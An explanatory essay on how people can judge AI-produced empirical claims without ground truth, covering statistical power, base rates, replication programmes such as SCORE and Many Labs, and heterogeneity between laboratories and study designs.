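# Overseeing AI scientific claims in fields where no ground truth can be checked

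## What it means to check an empirical claim

Some claims come with a check that settles them. A proof assistant is a program that verifies a mathematical proof step by step, and if it accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms. A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer. An empirical claim such as "this training reduces prejudice" or "this method makes AI models more honest" has no such check. It rests on a sample (these employees, these prompts), a measurement (a questionnaire, an honesty evaluation) and an inference from the measurements to a general conclusion, and any of these can fail while the others are sound. AI systems now write up such claims faster than people can test them. People who fund, publish or act on the results have to judge most of them without *ground truth*, a correct answer to compare their judgement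 with.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) ranks the available checks on eight levels, by whether passing a check means that the claim is true and by how hard it is for an AI system to pass without being right. Proof assistants are at the top, followed by software tests, then physical instruments and simulators. Human expert judgement is sixth, and an AI model's opinion of its own work is last. Most of the research agents in the survey depend on checks ranked fourth or lower.

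Even the strongest checks establish less than they seem to. A proof assistant cannot check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Code can run without an error and still implement the wrong algorithm, which *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to AI systems across the research process, lists as a major source of failure. Ding and colleagues conclude that one should grade each part of a piece of research separately, because a strong check on one part tends to make unchecked parts seem more credible. In a study of prejudice, for example, software can confirm the averages but not that the questionnaire measures prejudice.

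### A study and its numbers

In a hypothetical study, researchers randomly assign 200 employees of a company to two groups of 100. One group attends an afternoon workshop on prejudice, and the other works as usual. A month later everyone fills in a questionnaire that scores prejudice from 0 to 100. The workshop group averages 6 points lower.

Whether a 6-point difference is large depends on how much scores vary from person to person. If the standard deviation (the typical distance of a score from the average) is 20 points, the difference is 0.3 standard deviations. This ratio is one common *effect size*, a measure of how large a difference or relationship is, on a scale that allows comparison between studies. A correlation coefficient is another.

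The *p-value* is the probability of getting a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the workshop had no effect. Here it is about 0.035. By convention, researchers call a result with a p-value below 0.05 "statistically significant". People often misread the p-value as the probability that the claim is false.

*Statistical power* is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If the workshop lowers scores by 6 points, a study of 200 people will reach significance only about 56% of the time. If the real effect is 3 points, the chance drops to about 18%, and the researchers would need about 1,400 people to raise it to 80%. Low power also distorts the significant results. With 200 people, only a difference of about 5.6 points or more reaches significance, so if the real effect is 3 points, every significant result in the right direction will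 be nearly twice the real effect or more.

How likely a significant result is to be correct depends on the *base rate*, the share of claims in a set that are true (or, in some uses, that would replicate). Suppose 1,000 claims like this one are each tested in a study with 56% power, and one claim in five is true. Of the 200 true claims, 112 produce a significant result. Of the 800 false claims, 40 also do so by chance, at the 5% threshold. About 74% of the significant results are then correct. If only one claim in twenty is true, about 37% are correct, although every paper reports the same kind of p-value.

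### Three ways to repeat it

Researchers have been loose with the words for repeating a study. The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that coordinates large replication efforts, once ran "reproducibility projects" that studied what it now calls replicability. The definitions here follow those in the Center's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025).

*Reproducibility* means getting the same result from the same data with the same analysis. Someone takes the file with the 200 questionnaires, runs the original calculation and checks whether it gives 6 points and a p-value of 0.035. A mismatch would reveal a typing error, a missing file or an undocumented step. A match shows that the numbers in the paper came from the data in the way the paper describes. But rerunning the original code repeats any mistakes in it, such as swapping two columns.

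*Robustness* means getting a similar result from the same data with other reasonable analyses. Suppose one analyst adjusts for how prejudiced the employees were before the workshop and gets 4 points, while another drops the people who left early and gets 7. Both choices are defensible, so the difference between the results reflects uncertainty that the single published figure didn't show. But both analyses use the same 200 people and the same questionnaire. If the lottery happened to put employees who were more tolerant in some unrecorded way into the workshop group, reanalyzing the data won't reveal it.

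*Replicability* means getting a similar result when testing the same question on new data. Another team runs the same workshop for 200 employees of another company and finds a difference of 2 points, far from significant. The two results do not conflict, so the second does not show that the first study was wrong. If the workshop lowers scores by 4 points everywhere, each study missed the true effect by 2 points, and chance alone typically moves the result of a study this size by 2.8 points.

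So replication does not provide ground truth either. A second study with the original's sample size would fail 44% of the time even if the 6-point effect were exactly right, and would succeed about one time in forty if there were no effect. A faulty measurement is worse, because it can make replications of a false claim succeed. If the workshop merely teaches people which answers look good on a questionnaire, every faithful repetition will find lower scores even though the claim about prejudice is false.

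People also disagree about what counts as a successful replication. The largest recent effort is SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA to study the credibility of social and behavioural research. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) reports that 49% of SCORE's 164 replicated papers succeeded by the most common criterion, a significant result with the same pattern as the original. The project applied thirteen criteria in all, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on which was used (Lakens, 2026). Lakens objects to summarising these rates by their median, and the objection seems right because the criteria measure different things.

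Replication is still the usual proxy for truth. The original author, human or machine, had no chance to fit an analysis to the new data, so a replication exposes flukes and selective analysis that the other two kinds of repetition can miss. Its outcome also does not depend on whether a reviewer found the paper convincing, so one can use it to score reviewers and forecasters. However, a forecaster with a perfect record on replications has shown skill at predicting replications, which is not necessarily skill at identifying true claims. The Center for Open Science likewise does not treat "credible" as a synonym for "true".

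### Scoring a forecast

Research on such forecasts often uses two scores. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25. The *AUC* (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

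Suppose Ana and Ben each forecast whether three invented claims will replicate, and only the workshop claim does.

| Claim | Outcome | Ana's forecast | Squared gap | Ben's forecast | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The workshop reduces prejudice | 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| Reminder letters raise tax payments | 0 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Standing desks improve memory | 0 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
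| **Brier score** | | | **0.38** | | **0.10** |

Ana and Ben both have an AUC of 1, since each gave the one success a higher forecast than either failure. If the letters had replicated and the workshop had failed, both would have had an AUC of 0.5, because each gave the letters a higher forecast than the standing desks but a lower one than the workshop. Their Brier scores are far apart because Ana ranked the claims correctly but expected too many of them to hold, and she would have had a better Brier score if she had forecast 50% for every claim.

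Experts can get scores like Ana's too. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* compared groups of expert and novice researchers who forecast whether replications of preclinical cancer studies would reach significance, and the groups' average Brier scores were between 0.42 and 0.56. Ana is as useful as Ben for choosing which claims to test, because that only requires a good ranking, but deciding whether to act on a claim that nobody will test requires a probability that is about right.

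### Why some work resists checking

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) adopts the AI researcher Jan Leike's spectrum between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A *crisp task* has clear evaluation criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answer, as with proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment. A *fuzzy task* lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree, as they do about what a research paper implies. Fuzziness alone does no harm, since people recognise buses in photographs perfectly well even though nobody can write down the full rule for doing so. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, where, they argue, errors pass undetected.

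An empirical study combines crisp tasks, such as computing the difference between two sets of 100 questionnaires, with fuzzy ones, such as deciding whether the questionnaire measures prejudice or whether one company can represent others. The honesty claim also involves both. Bowkis and colleagues contrast predicting the results of existing honesty evaluations, which can be checked against an answer key, with designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, which can't. If the existing evaluations measure honesty badly, predicting their results perfectly does little to establish whether a model is honest.

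*Scalable oversight* means supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check unaided. Some methods break a hard judgement into smaller ones that a person can manage. Others have two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.

When people say that nobody can check a claim, they may mean only that checking it would take a lot of time and resources. The workshop's average effect across a given company is a definite quantity, and researchers could estimate it well with 1,400 employees and enough time. SCORE, for example, involved 865 researchers, began in 2019 and reported its main results in 2026. Replicating those 164 papers was a large part of the work, alongside reproductions, reanalyses and forecasts.

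Another difficulty is that some claims can be checked only after the decision that depends on them. Ding and colleagues give the example of an AI system that predicts a clinical trial's result to help design the trial. Until the trial has run, there is no outcome to compare with the prediction, whatever the budget. Scientists usually accept such delays and correct their mistakes later. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues, who give this example, argue that safety research on advanced AI cannot rely on later correction, because an overoptimistic assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

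Some questions have no single answer until someone specifies a place, a population and a time. A workshop meant to reduce prejudice may work in a company whose managers attend it and do nothing in one where they mock it. Ten more studies in ten more companies will not converge on a single effect, because the effect differs from company to company. They will show how much it varies, which is useful but doesn't answer the original question. Paying for more studies helps only after someone has specified which company the decision concerns.

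### The overseer's problem

The Autonomous Policy Evaluation project at the University of Zurich uses AI agents to write complete economics papers, from downloading public data to producing the finished manuscript. *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026) reports that the project had generated 1,000 papers by 13 April 2026. An AI model compares the papers in pairs, with instructions to reward credible methods and penalise weak ones, and a rating system turns the results into a ranking. Papers by human economists ranked much higher on average than the agents' papers. But the ranking is among the weakest kinds of check on an empirical claim, because it reflects one model's preferences between manuscripts and uses no new data.

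The wider scientific literature is growing too. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, up from 20,569 two years earlier. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, the post announcing arXiv's tighter limit on submissions per person, Boboris (2026) writes that AI tools are helping to drive the increase. The limit took effect on 1 October, and arXiv received about 42,000 papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

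Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, explains why the volume of papers matters so much. Writing a plausible paper used to take expertise and months of work, which kept out many unreliable papers before any reviewer saw them. AI has removed much of that effort but has not made checking easier to the same degree, and every reader who wants to verify a paper has to reconstruct its argument from scratch. The system copes only while the effort of checking one paper, multiplied by the number of papers, stays within the community's capacity. Ma doubts that better AI will restore the balance by itself, since a better writer produces many more papers with little extra effort while a better checker still has to go through them one at a time. That seems too pessimistic in principle, because checking would scale with computing power, just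 as writing does, if AI reviewers became both inexpensive to run and accurate, though whether they are accurate is an empirical question.

An overseer may have 1,000 claims and enough money for only 20 replications, but must still decide what to do about every claim. Setting a claim aside is also a decision, and it loses the benefit of acting if the claim is true. Suppose that acting on a false claim does three times as much damage as acting on a true one does good. The overseer should then act only on claims with more than a 75% chance of being true. In the earlier example, where one claim in five was true, a significant result raised that chance to 74%, just below the threshold. Where one in twenty was true, it raised the chance to only 37%. So an overseer could be much closer to acting on one paper than on another, even if both were of the same quality and had the same p-values.

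## How often published findings replicate

The overseer's decision in that example depended on the base rate. For published research, the best evidence about base rates comes from programmes that repeat studies one at a time. The organisers choose findings from prominent journals by a fixed rule. A new team tests each finding on new data, following an analysis plan written beforehand, and the organisers publish every result. Roughly half of the findings have replicated, though the rate varies a good deal with the field and the definition of success.

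### The earlier programmes

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reports replications of 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three psychology journals. The replication teams used the original materials where they could and sent their plans to the original authors for comment. The replications had an average power of 92%, so about 89 of the 97 positive findings should have reached significance again if all were true and accurately measured, but only 35 did. Findings from cognitive psychology replicated more often (21 of 42) than those from social psychology (14 of 55).

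*Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, 2016) reports replications of 18 experiments from two leading economics journals. *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, 2018) reports replications of 21 social science experiments, with samples about five times as large as the originals.

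In cancer biology, *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) reports on attempts to repeat 50 laboratory experiments from 23 high-impact papers. The project had planned to repeat 193. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes one obstacle: the data needed to calculate effect sizes were public for only four of the 193. The 50 repeated experiments contained 158 effects, and the researchers could compare the original and new numbers for 97 positive effects.

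| Programme | Positive findings compared | Significant again, in the same direction | Replication effects as a share of the originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 97 | 36% | 49% |
| Economics | 18 | 61% | 66% |
| *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 62% | about 50% |
| Cancer biology | 97 | 43% | 15% |

The fields can't be reliably ranked from this table. The economics figure comes from only 18 experiments and is compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 83%, and the cancer project measured effect sizes on a different scale from the others.

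### SCORE

SCORE was much broader. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) started from a random sample of 3,900 papers published from 2009 to 2018 in 62 business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology journals. They made 1,500 of these papers available for replication. Selection from the 1,500 was not random, because each paper needed a team with the right skills, interest and resources. Teams began work on 198 papers and finished 164, testing 274 claims. They collected new data for 98 papers and found existing data that the original researchers hadn't used for the other 66.

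Of the 274 claims, 151 (55%) replicated, meaning that the new result was significant and had the same pattern as the original. The 49% figure in the previous section counts each paper once, no matter how many of its claims the teams tested. Counted that way, 40% of papers showed no significant effect when retested, and 10% showed a significant effect with an opposing pattern.

For 80% of the papers, effects were also smaller in the replications than in the original studies. The median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10. For an experiment like the workshop, that is a drop from about 10 points on the prejudice scale to about 4.

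Replication rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63% in education, but education contributed only 13 papers, and differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Economics had the lowest rate here but did well in the 2016 project, which tested only laboratory experiments. This suggests that the choice of studies matters as much as the field.

The 49% may not apply to new claims. SCORE tested only positive findings, mostly from well-known journals. Many of those journals have since begun to require authors to share data and code, and the Center for Open Science thinks this may have raised the rate. SCORE also didn't choose its sample to represent papers written by AI systems, which could replicate more or less often.

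### What counts as a success

These rates all use statistical significance as the criterion for replication. SCORE's other twelve criteria gave quite different rates on largely the same papers.

Several criteria use a *95% confidence interval*, a range around an estimate, calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of studies. One criterion is whether the replication's interval contains the original effect, and another is whether the original's interval contains the replication effect. A *prediction interval* is wider because it allows for chance error in both studies. *Meta-analysis* pools the two studies, giving more weight to the more precise one, and the replication counts as a success if the combined effect is significant.

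Two examples get almost opposite results on these criteria. The first is a composite of SCORE's medians, with an original study of 206 people that found a correlation of 0.25 and a replication with 545 people that found 0.10. The second is the workshop study, which found a 6-point result, and its equally large replication, which found 2 points.

| The replication succeeds if | SCORE papers that succeeded | SCORE composite | Workshop |
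|---|---|---|---|
| It is significant, with the same pattern | 49% | Yes | No |
| Its confidence interval contains the original effect | 29% | No | Yes |
| The original's confidence interval contains its effect | 39% | No | Yes |
| Its effect lies in the prediction interval | 51% | Yes, barely | Yes |
| The pooled effect is significant | 75% | Yes | Yes, barely |

The composite replication is large, so its confidence interval is narrow, from 0.02 to 0.18. That range excludes zero, so the result is significant, but it also excludes the original estimate of 0.25. The workshop replication has an interval from about −3.6 to 7.6 points, which contains both zero and the original estimate of 6.

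Imprecise studies therefore pass the interval tests easily. Errington and colleagues point out the irony that the more uncertain an original finding is, the harder it is for a replication to contradict it. Pooling is also lenient, because every original study in SCORE had a positive result, so half of the pooled evidence was favourable before the replication began.

Such disagreements are common. In the cancer project, 13 of the 97 positive effects passed the first three tests in the table, 40 failed all three, and the other 44 (45%) passed some and failed others. Asking the people who ran the replications doesn't settle the matter either, because in SCORE their own judgements of success matched statistical significance almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.98.

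Tyner and colleagues do not name a best method, but they suggest comparing effect sizes when the precise size matters, not just whether the effect is above zero. For an overseer, the replication's own estimate and confidence interval will usually be more useful than any of the thirteen verdicts. For example, a company deciding whether to pay for the workshop wants to know how many points it is likely to get.

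### Why published effects shrink

Much of the shrinkage comes from selection. Journals mostly publish significant results. Of the 3,066 claims extracted from 200 of the SCORE papers, 90% were significant. A result reaches significance when the real effect and luck together are large enough, so published results contain more good luck than bad. A replication has only average luck. As the workshop example showed, the exaggeration is greatest when power is low, because a weak study needs more luck to reach significance. Failed replications are also hard to publish. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, failed to match the results of an AI paper, and a journal rejected the report for lacking novelty, according to The New York Times (2026).

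Flexible analysis inflates published effects further. Researchers can choose which outcome to report, whom to exclude and what to adjust for, and if they choose after seeing the results, they may keep the version with the largest effect. Someone who runs five independent tests on noise has a 23% chance of at least one result that is significant at the 5% level. Different analyses of the same data aren't independent, so the chance would be lower, but still above 5%.

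A rough calculation suggests that selection alone does not explain the whole drop in SCORE. If the true correlation in the composite example is 0.10, original studies of 206 people that reach significance in the right direction would report about 0.18 on average, only about halfway from 0.10 to 0.25. Flexible analysis and real differences between the studies could each account for some of the rest. But one pair of medians is a crude summary of more than 150 papers, so the halfway figure is weak evidence.

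False findings and exaggerated true ones both seem to contribute to the smaller effects found in replications. In the *Nature* and *Science* project, Camerer and colleagues estimated that 67% of the findings were true and that the true effects were 71% as large as published. If the false findings have no effect, the average effect should be 0.67 × 0.71, or 48%, of the published size, which is close to the replications' result of about 50%.

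### How many significant findings are true

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, made famous a formula that generalises the earlier count of 1,000 claims. Let π be the base rate of true hypotheses, 1−β the power and α the significance threshold. The share of significant findings that are true is then

(1−β)π / [(1−β)π + α(1−π)]

The numerator is the proportion of all tests in which the hypothesis is true and the result is significant. The denominator adds the proportion in which the hypothesis is false but the result reaches significance by chance.

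If one in ten tested hypotheses is true, power is 80% and the significance threshold is 0.05, then 8% of tests produce true positives and 4.5% produce false positives, so 64% of the significant findings are true.

The formula is easier to use with odds. The odds that a hypothesis is true start at 1 to 9, and a significant result multiplies them by power divided by the significance threshold, here 0.8/0.05 = 16. The new odds are 16 to 9, or 64% as before. Cutting the power to 20% reduces the multiplier to 4 and the share of findings that are true to 31%. Flexible analysis that raises the real rate of false alarms from 5% to 20% has the same effect, with power still at 80%.

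The same reasoning applies to medical tests, as *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* explains. Even with a good test, most positive results are false if the disease is rare enough. Early research on genes and disease may have produced mostly false positives for the same reason. *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites a survey in which only six of 166 reported associations replicated consistently, although low power and selective publication also played a part.

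Repeating a study helps a lot in judging whether its finding is true. In the example where the finding has a 64% chance of being true, a successful replication with 80% power raises that chance to 98%, because a false claim would reach significance in the same direction as the original only one time in forty. A failed replication lowers it to 27%. These figures assume that the two studies do not share a flaw, such as a questionnaire that measures the wrong thing.

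SCORE's 49% replication rate can differ greatly from the share of the original findings that were true, because replications can miss true effects. If the replications detected 90% of the true effects, about 53% of the findings must have been true to produce that rate. If they detected only 65%, about 75% must have been. SCORE's median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. But published effects are inflated, and a study of 545 people has only a 65% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10, the median across true and false claims. True claims presumably have larger effects than that, so the 75% is probably too high. Even so, many of the failed replications could have tested true claims with small effects.

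Critics have attacked the conclusion in Ioannidis's title more than his algebra. In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, Goodman and Greenland (2007) agree that more claims are false than many people suspect, but they call the proof partly circular because the model limits in advance how much evidence any study can provide. The formula also treats every significant result alike, whether the p-value is 0.049 or 0.0001, and it sorts hypotheses into true and false even though real effects vary in size. The hypothesis that a workshop lowers prejudice would count as true even if the drop were only a tenth of a point. The formula shows how much power and the base rate matter, but it doesn't provide an estimate of the base rate.

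### Cheaper signs of credibility

An overseer who can pay for only a few replications would like a cheaper way to judge which claims to believe. In *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, Abatayo and colleagues looked for one in the SCORE data and found mostly weak relationships. The correlations among reproducibility, robustness and replicability were 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23. The correlation between reproducibility and robustness is probably inaccurate, because a paper's chance of being reanalysed depended partly on whether it had reproduced. These measures were generally even less related to other possible indicators of credibility, with a median absolute correlation of 0.08 and a range from 0.01 to 0.55.

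Replication and reproducibility rates were also mismatched within disciplines. Education had the highest replication rate, 63%, and the lowest reproducibility rate, 25%. Economics had the lowest replication rate, but its reproducibility rate was 70%, probably in part because economists share their data more often.

Some of this weakness is noise, because whether a single replication succeeds is partly luck, and luck lowers the correlation with everything else, including signs that do track the truth. Still, an overseer who has confirmed that a paper's code reproduces its numbers has learned little about whether the finding would hold up on new data. Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, also warns against turning good research practices into an all-or-nothing checklist. He argued in an interview with Brown (2026), *A More Mature Approach to Credibility Is Needed*, that almost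 no research would pass.

The strength of the original evidence is a somewhat better guide to whether a finding will replicate. In the economics project, seven of the eight experiments with an original p-value below 0.01 replicated, compared with four of the other ten. In the psychology project, findings with smaller original p-values replicated more often (correlation −0.33), while the experience of the original team was almost uncorrelated with replication success (−0.07).

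### When the conditions have changed

Researchers whose findings fail to replicate often reply that the new study differed from the original in an important way. *Are we truly special and unique?* describes a failed attempt in Spain to repeat an American experiment on reminders of death. Reviewers suggested that Spaniards might fear death less than Americans, or care less about being unique. The replicators thought these explanations unlikely but could not rule them out.

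No study can be repeated exactly, so a failed replication does not always show that the original finding was wrong. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that featured President Obama. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president or the leader of the participants' own country, and the right choice depends on a theory of why the effect occurred. *The Impact of Complexity on Methods and Findings in Psychological Science* goes further and argues that psychological effects should vary with context and time, so psychologists should not expect the replication rates of physics.

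In *Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”* (2016), Gilbert, King and colleagues used a version of this argument against the 2015 results, which they considered consistent with high reproducibility. They noted that the original authors had not endorsed the plans for some replications, and argued that departures from the original methods had biased those replications towards failure. The psychologist Dorothy Bishop, who blogs as deevybee (2018), answered that a missing endorsement did not necessarily mean the plan was flawed, because some authors had not responded. Authors who doubted their own finding may also have been slower to endorse a test of it. The collaboration replied in *Response to Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”* (2016) that the data allowed both optimistic and pessimistic readings and did not yet justify either.

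Later evidence makes changed conditions hard to accept as the main explanation. If conditions merely differed between studies, effects should grow about as often as they shrink, but in the cancer project 94 of 97 shrank. Errington and colleagues also calculated that 87% of the replications should have reached significance if they were statistically consistent with the originals, or 85% after an approximate allowance for real variation between the studies. Only 43% did, with a confidence interval whose upper limit was 62%.

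Replications may show weaker effects because the original researchers had found the conditions in which the effect was strongest, so that any change would weaken it. Even then, the published claim was too broad, and someone who wants to apply it elsewhere will be disappointed. The explanation also fits poorly with the 2015 data. Effects that the original researchers had already shown more than once, in somewhat different experiments, should be less sensitive to conditions, but Kunert (2016) found in *Internal conceptual replications do not increase independent replication success* that they replicated no better than others. Selective reporting could explain this, because researchers who can get one significant result through flexible analysis can often get a second.

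One result in SCORE favours the defenders. Replications found significant effects with an opposing pattern in 10% of the papers, or about 16. Chance alone would produce only about four, even if every original claim were false. Some effects may reverse between settings, but hidden biases in either study could also be responsible. A single replication cannot separate these explanations, because the people, place, year and research team usually all change at once. To find out how much the setting matters, many laboratories have to run the same study at about the same time.

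## How much results vary between laboratories

A series of projects called Many Labs has measured how much psychology results vary between laboratories. The organisers write one protocol, and each laboratory runs it on its own participants. Chance makes the results differ, by an amount that depends on the sample sizes. Any further variation must come from the people or places, because the procedure is nearly identical everywhere.

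*Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) reported the first Many Labs project, which compared laboratory with online samples and American participants with others. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) covered 36 countries and territories and included some effects that researchers expected to vary with culture. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) tested the common belief that students who take part late in the semester give worse data. *Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) tested whether failed replications would succeed once experts had improved the protocols.

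| Project | Findings | Samples | Participants | Findings that replicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many Labs 1 | 13 | 36 | 6,344 | 10, and one weakly |
| Many Labs 2 | 28 | 125, about half for each finding | 15,305 | 15, or 14 at a stricter threshold |
| Many Labs 3 | 10 | 21 | 3,433 | 3 |
| Many Labs 5 | 10 | 3 to 9 laboratories per finding | Median of about 1,280 per finding | 2, with the improved protocols |

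(Many Labs 4 tested only one finding.) The organisers hand-picked the findings, and the first project included some that were well known to be reliable, so these rates are weak evidence about psychology as a whole. The projects are more useful for measuring how much the results for one finding vary from place to place.

The weak result in the first project was related to the workshop claim. In the original British study, non-Muslims who imagined meeting a Muslim stranger became more willing to have contact with Muslims. In the replication, the effect was significant in the expected direction at four of the 36 sites and in the opposite direction at one. The pooled effect across all sites was barely above zero. Someone who saw only one of the four positive results could not have known that it was unusual.

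### Separating context from chance

The standard model splits the result at each site into three parts:

observed effect at site *j* = μ + u<sub>j</sub> + e<sub>j</sub>

Here μ is the average true effect across all settings, and u<sub>j</sub> is the difference between the true effect at site *j* and that average. The standard deviation of these differences, τ (tau), measures *heterogeneity*, the real variation between sites. The term e<sub>j</sub> is sampling noise, which shrinks as the site recruits more people. If τ is zero, every site has the same true effect and the results differ only by chance. Researchers estimate τ from how much more the results vary than sampling noise alone would produce at those sample sizes.

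Suppose many companies have tested the workshop. The average effect is 0.30 standard deviations (6 points on the prejudice scale) and τ is 0.15 (3 points). If the true effects follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie within 1.96 × 0.15 of the average:

0.30 ± 0.29, or roughly 0.01 to 0.59

This is a prediction interval for the true effect in a new setting. In a company that hasn't tried the workshop, the true reduction in prejudice is probably between 0.1 and 11.9 points. The workshop will almost certainly help, but in about one company in eleven it will help by less than 2 points, which may not justify spending an afternoon on it. If the new company runs its own study with 200 employees, sampling noise widens the range of likely results to between −0.10 and 0.70.

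More data on the average does not remove this uncertainty. If 50 companies each test 200 people, the confidence interval for the average effect is only 0.24 to 0.36, but the prediction interval for the next company runs from about 0 to 0.60. Papers usually report the confidence interval, which readers can easily mistake for the prediction interval.

### How much the setting matters

In the first two projects, results depended heavily on the effect being studied and hardly at all on the sample. In Many Labs 2, the intraclass correlation (roughly, the share of variation that a grouping accounts for) was 0.78 for effects and 0.004 for samples. These figures understate the importance of the setting. The 28 effects ranged from slightly below zero to 1.8 standard deviations, so differences between effects were bound to account for much of the variation. The figure for samples would also be near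 zero if each site had strong results for some effects and weak results for others.

Klein and colleagues examined each of the 28 effects separately and found statistically significant heterogeneity for 11, eight of which were among the ten largest effects. They estimated τ at 0.24 for one effect, near 0.10 for eight others and near zero for the remaining 19, and concluded that heterogeneity was mostly slight.

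These τ values appear to be in correlation units, so they would be about twice as large on the scale used for the workshop. For one effect, tested on about 134 people per sample, Klein and colleagues reported a τ of 0.10 and attributed 65% of the variation between samples to real differences. That percentage implies a τ of about 0.10 in correlation units but about 0.24 in standard deviations. They also attributed 65% of the variation to real differences for an effect with a reported τ of zero, so at least that zero must be the result of rounding. The "slight" heterogeneity in some of these effects was therefore probably larger than in the workshop example.

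This variation hardly matters for large effects. An effect of 1.8 standard deviations that varies by 0.3 will show up almost everywhere, and eight of the findings that replicated were significant in at least 89% of the individual samples. The variation matters more for the effect with a τ of 0.24, which is people's tendency to assume that rich residents live in the north of a city. Its average correlation was only about 0.2, so the model implies a reversed effect in about a fifth of settings. This is plausible because the rich live in the north of some cities and the south of others. The original study had already found opposite results in the United States and Hong Kong.

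*Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) compiles 70 estimates of this kind from 13 multi-laboratory papers. The estimated heterogeneity was zero for 19 of them. Among the 46 measured in standard deviations, the median τ was 0.06 and the highest was 0.69. With a τ of 0.06, the prediction interval for the workshop would be 0.18 to 0.42. The typical effect therefore varies fairly little between the populations that these projects sampled, provided that researchers use exactly the same procedure.

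### When the procedure changes too

Most people who apply a finding do not copy the original procedure exactly. *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this matters. Forty-five research teams each designed an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour. About half the teams measured cheating or deception, and most of the others measured donations or generosity towards other participants. Huber and colleagues then randomly assigned 18,123 people from one online platform to the designs, so differences between populations could not explain differences in the results.

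On average, competition made behaviour slightly less moral, by 0.09 standard deviations. When all designs were analysed the same way, the standard deviation of true effects across designs (τ) was 0.17, about twice the average effect. Seven designs showed a harmful effect and two showed a beneficial one at the conventional 5% threshold. The prediction interval for another design of this kind runs from about −0.42 to 0.25, and about 30% of such designs would have a beneficial true effect. Any of the 45 teams could have published an honest, well-powered paper whose conclusion most of the other designs did not support.

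Choosing the best designs may do little to reduce this variation. Each team rated the quality of ten other designs before the data came in, and these ratings explained almost none of the variation in effects. Evidence of heterogeneity was weaker among the higher-rated half of designs, so quality may still matter somewhat.

Across this experiment and one other project, Holzmeister and colleagues found a median τ of 0.23 between designs, compared with 0.06 between populations. The comparison is rough because the design figure comes from 11 estimates covering only six hypotheses. Variation between analysts also appears to be large, as the next section discusses.

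They also calculated how heterogeneity changes the share of significant findings that are true. If 30% of tested hypotheses are true and studies have 90% power, the formula from the previous section gives 88.5%. Now suppose that results vary across equally reasonable studies twice as much as they would from sampling noise alone. The usual test does not allow for the extra variation, so an effect that averages zero across those studies will reach significance about 33% of the time instead of 5%, and the power to detect a real average effect falls to about 74%. Only 49% of significant findings would then be true in the general sense that readers usually care about.

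The Stockholm School of Economics, where two of the authors work, suggests in its announcement of the paper that a conservative reader should double the standard errors and confidence intervals in published research. For the original workshop study, the interval would widen from 0.5 to 11.5 points to −5.1 to 17.1 points. Doubling is too harsh for someone who plans to run the same workshop in a similar company, since differences in population alone usually add little variation. It is more reasonable for someone who has read only that "diversity training reduces prejudice" and plans to design a course.

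### Do hidden moderators explain failed replications?

A *moderator* is a condition that makes an effect stronger or weaker, such as the participants' culture. Explaining a failed replication by saying that conditions had changed, as described in the previous section, means assuming a moderator that nobody had noticed. Almost any claim can be defended with this explanation unless someone tests it.

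If context explained the failed replications, an effect that was strong in the original laboratory should also have been strong at some of the new sites in the Many Labs projects. For three of the 13 findings in the first project, the original effect was larger than at any of the 36 sites. Effects that averaged about zero in Many Labs 2 also tended to be near zero at every site, and only one of them varied significantly between sites on the main test of heterogeneity.

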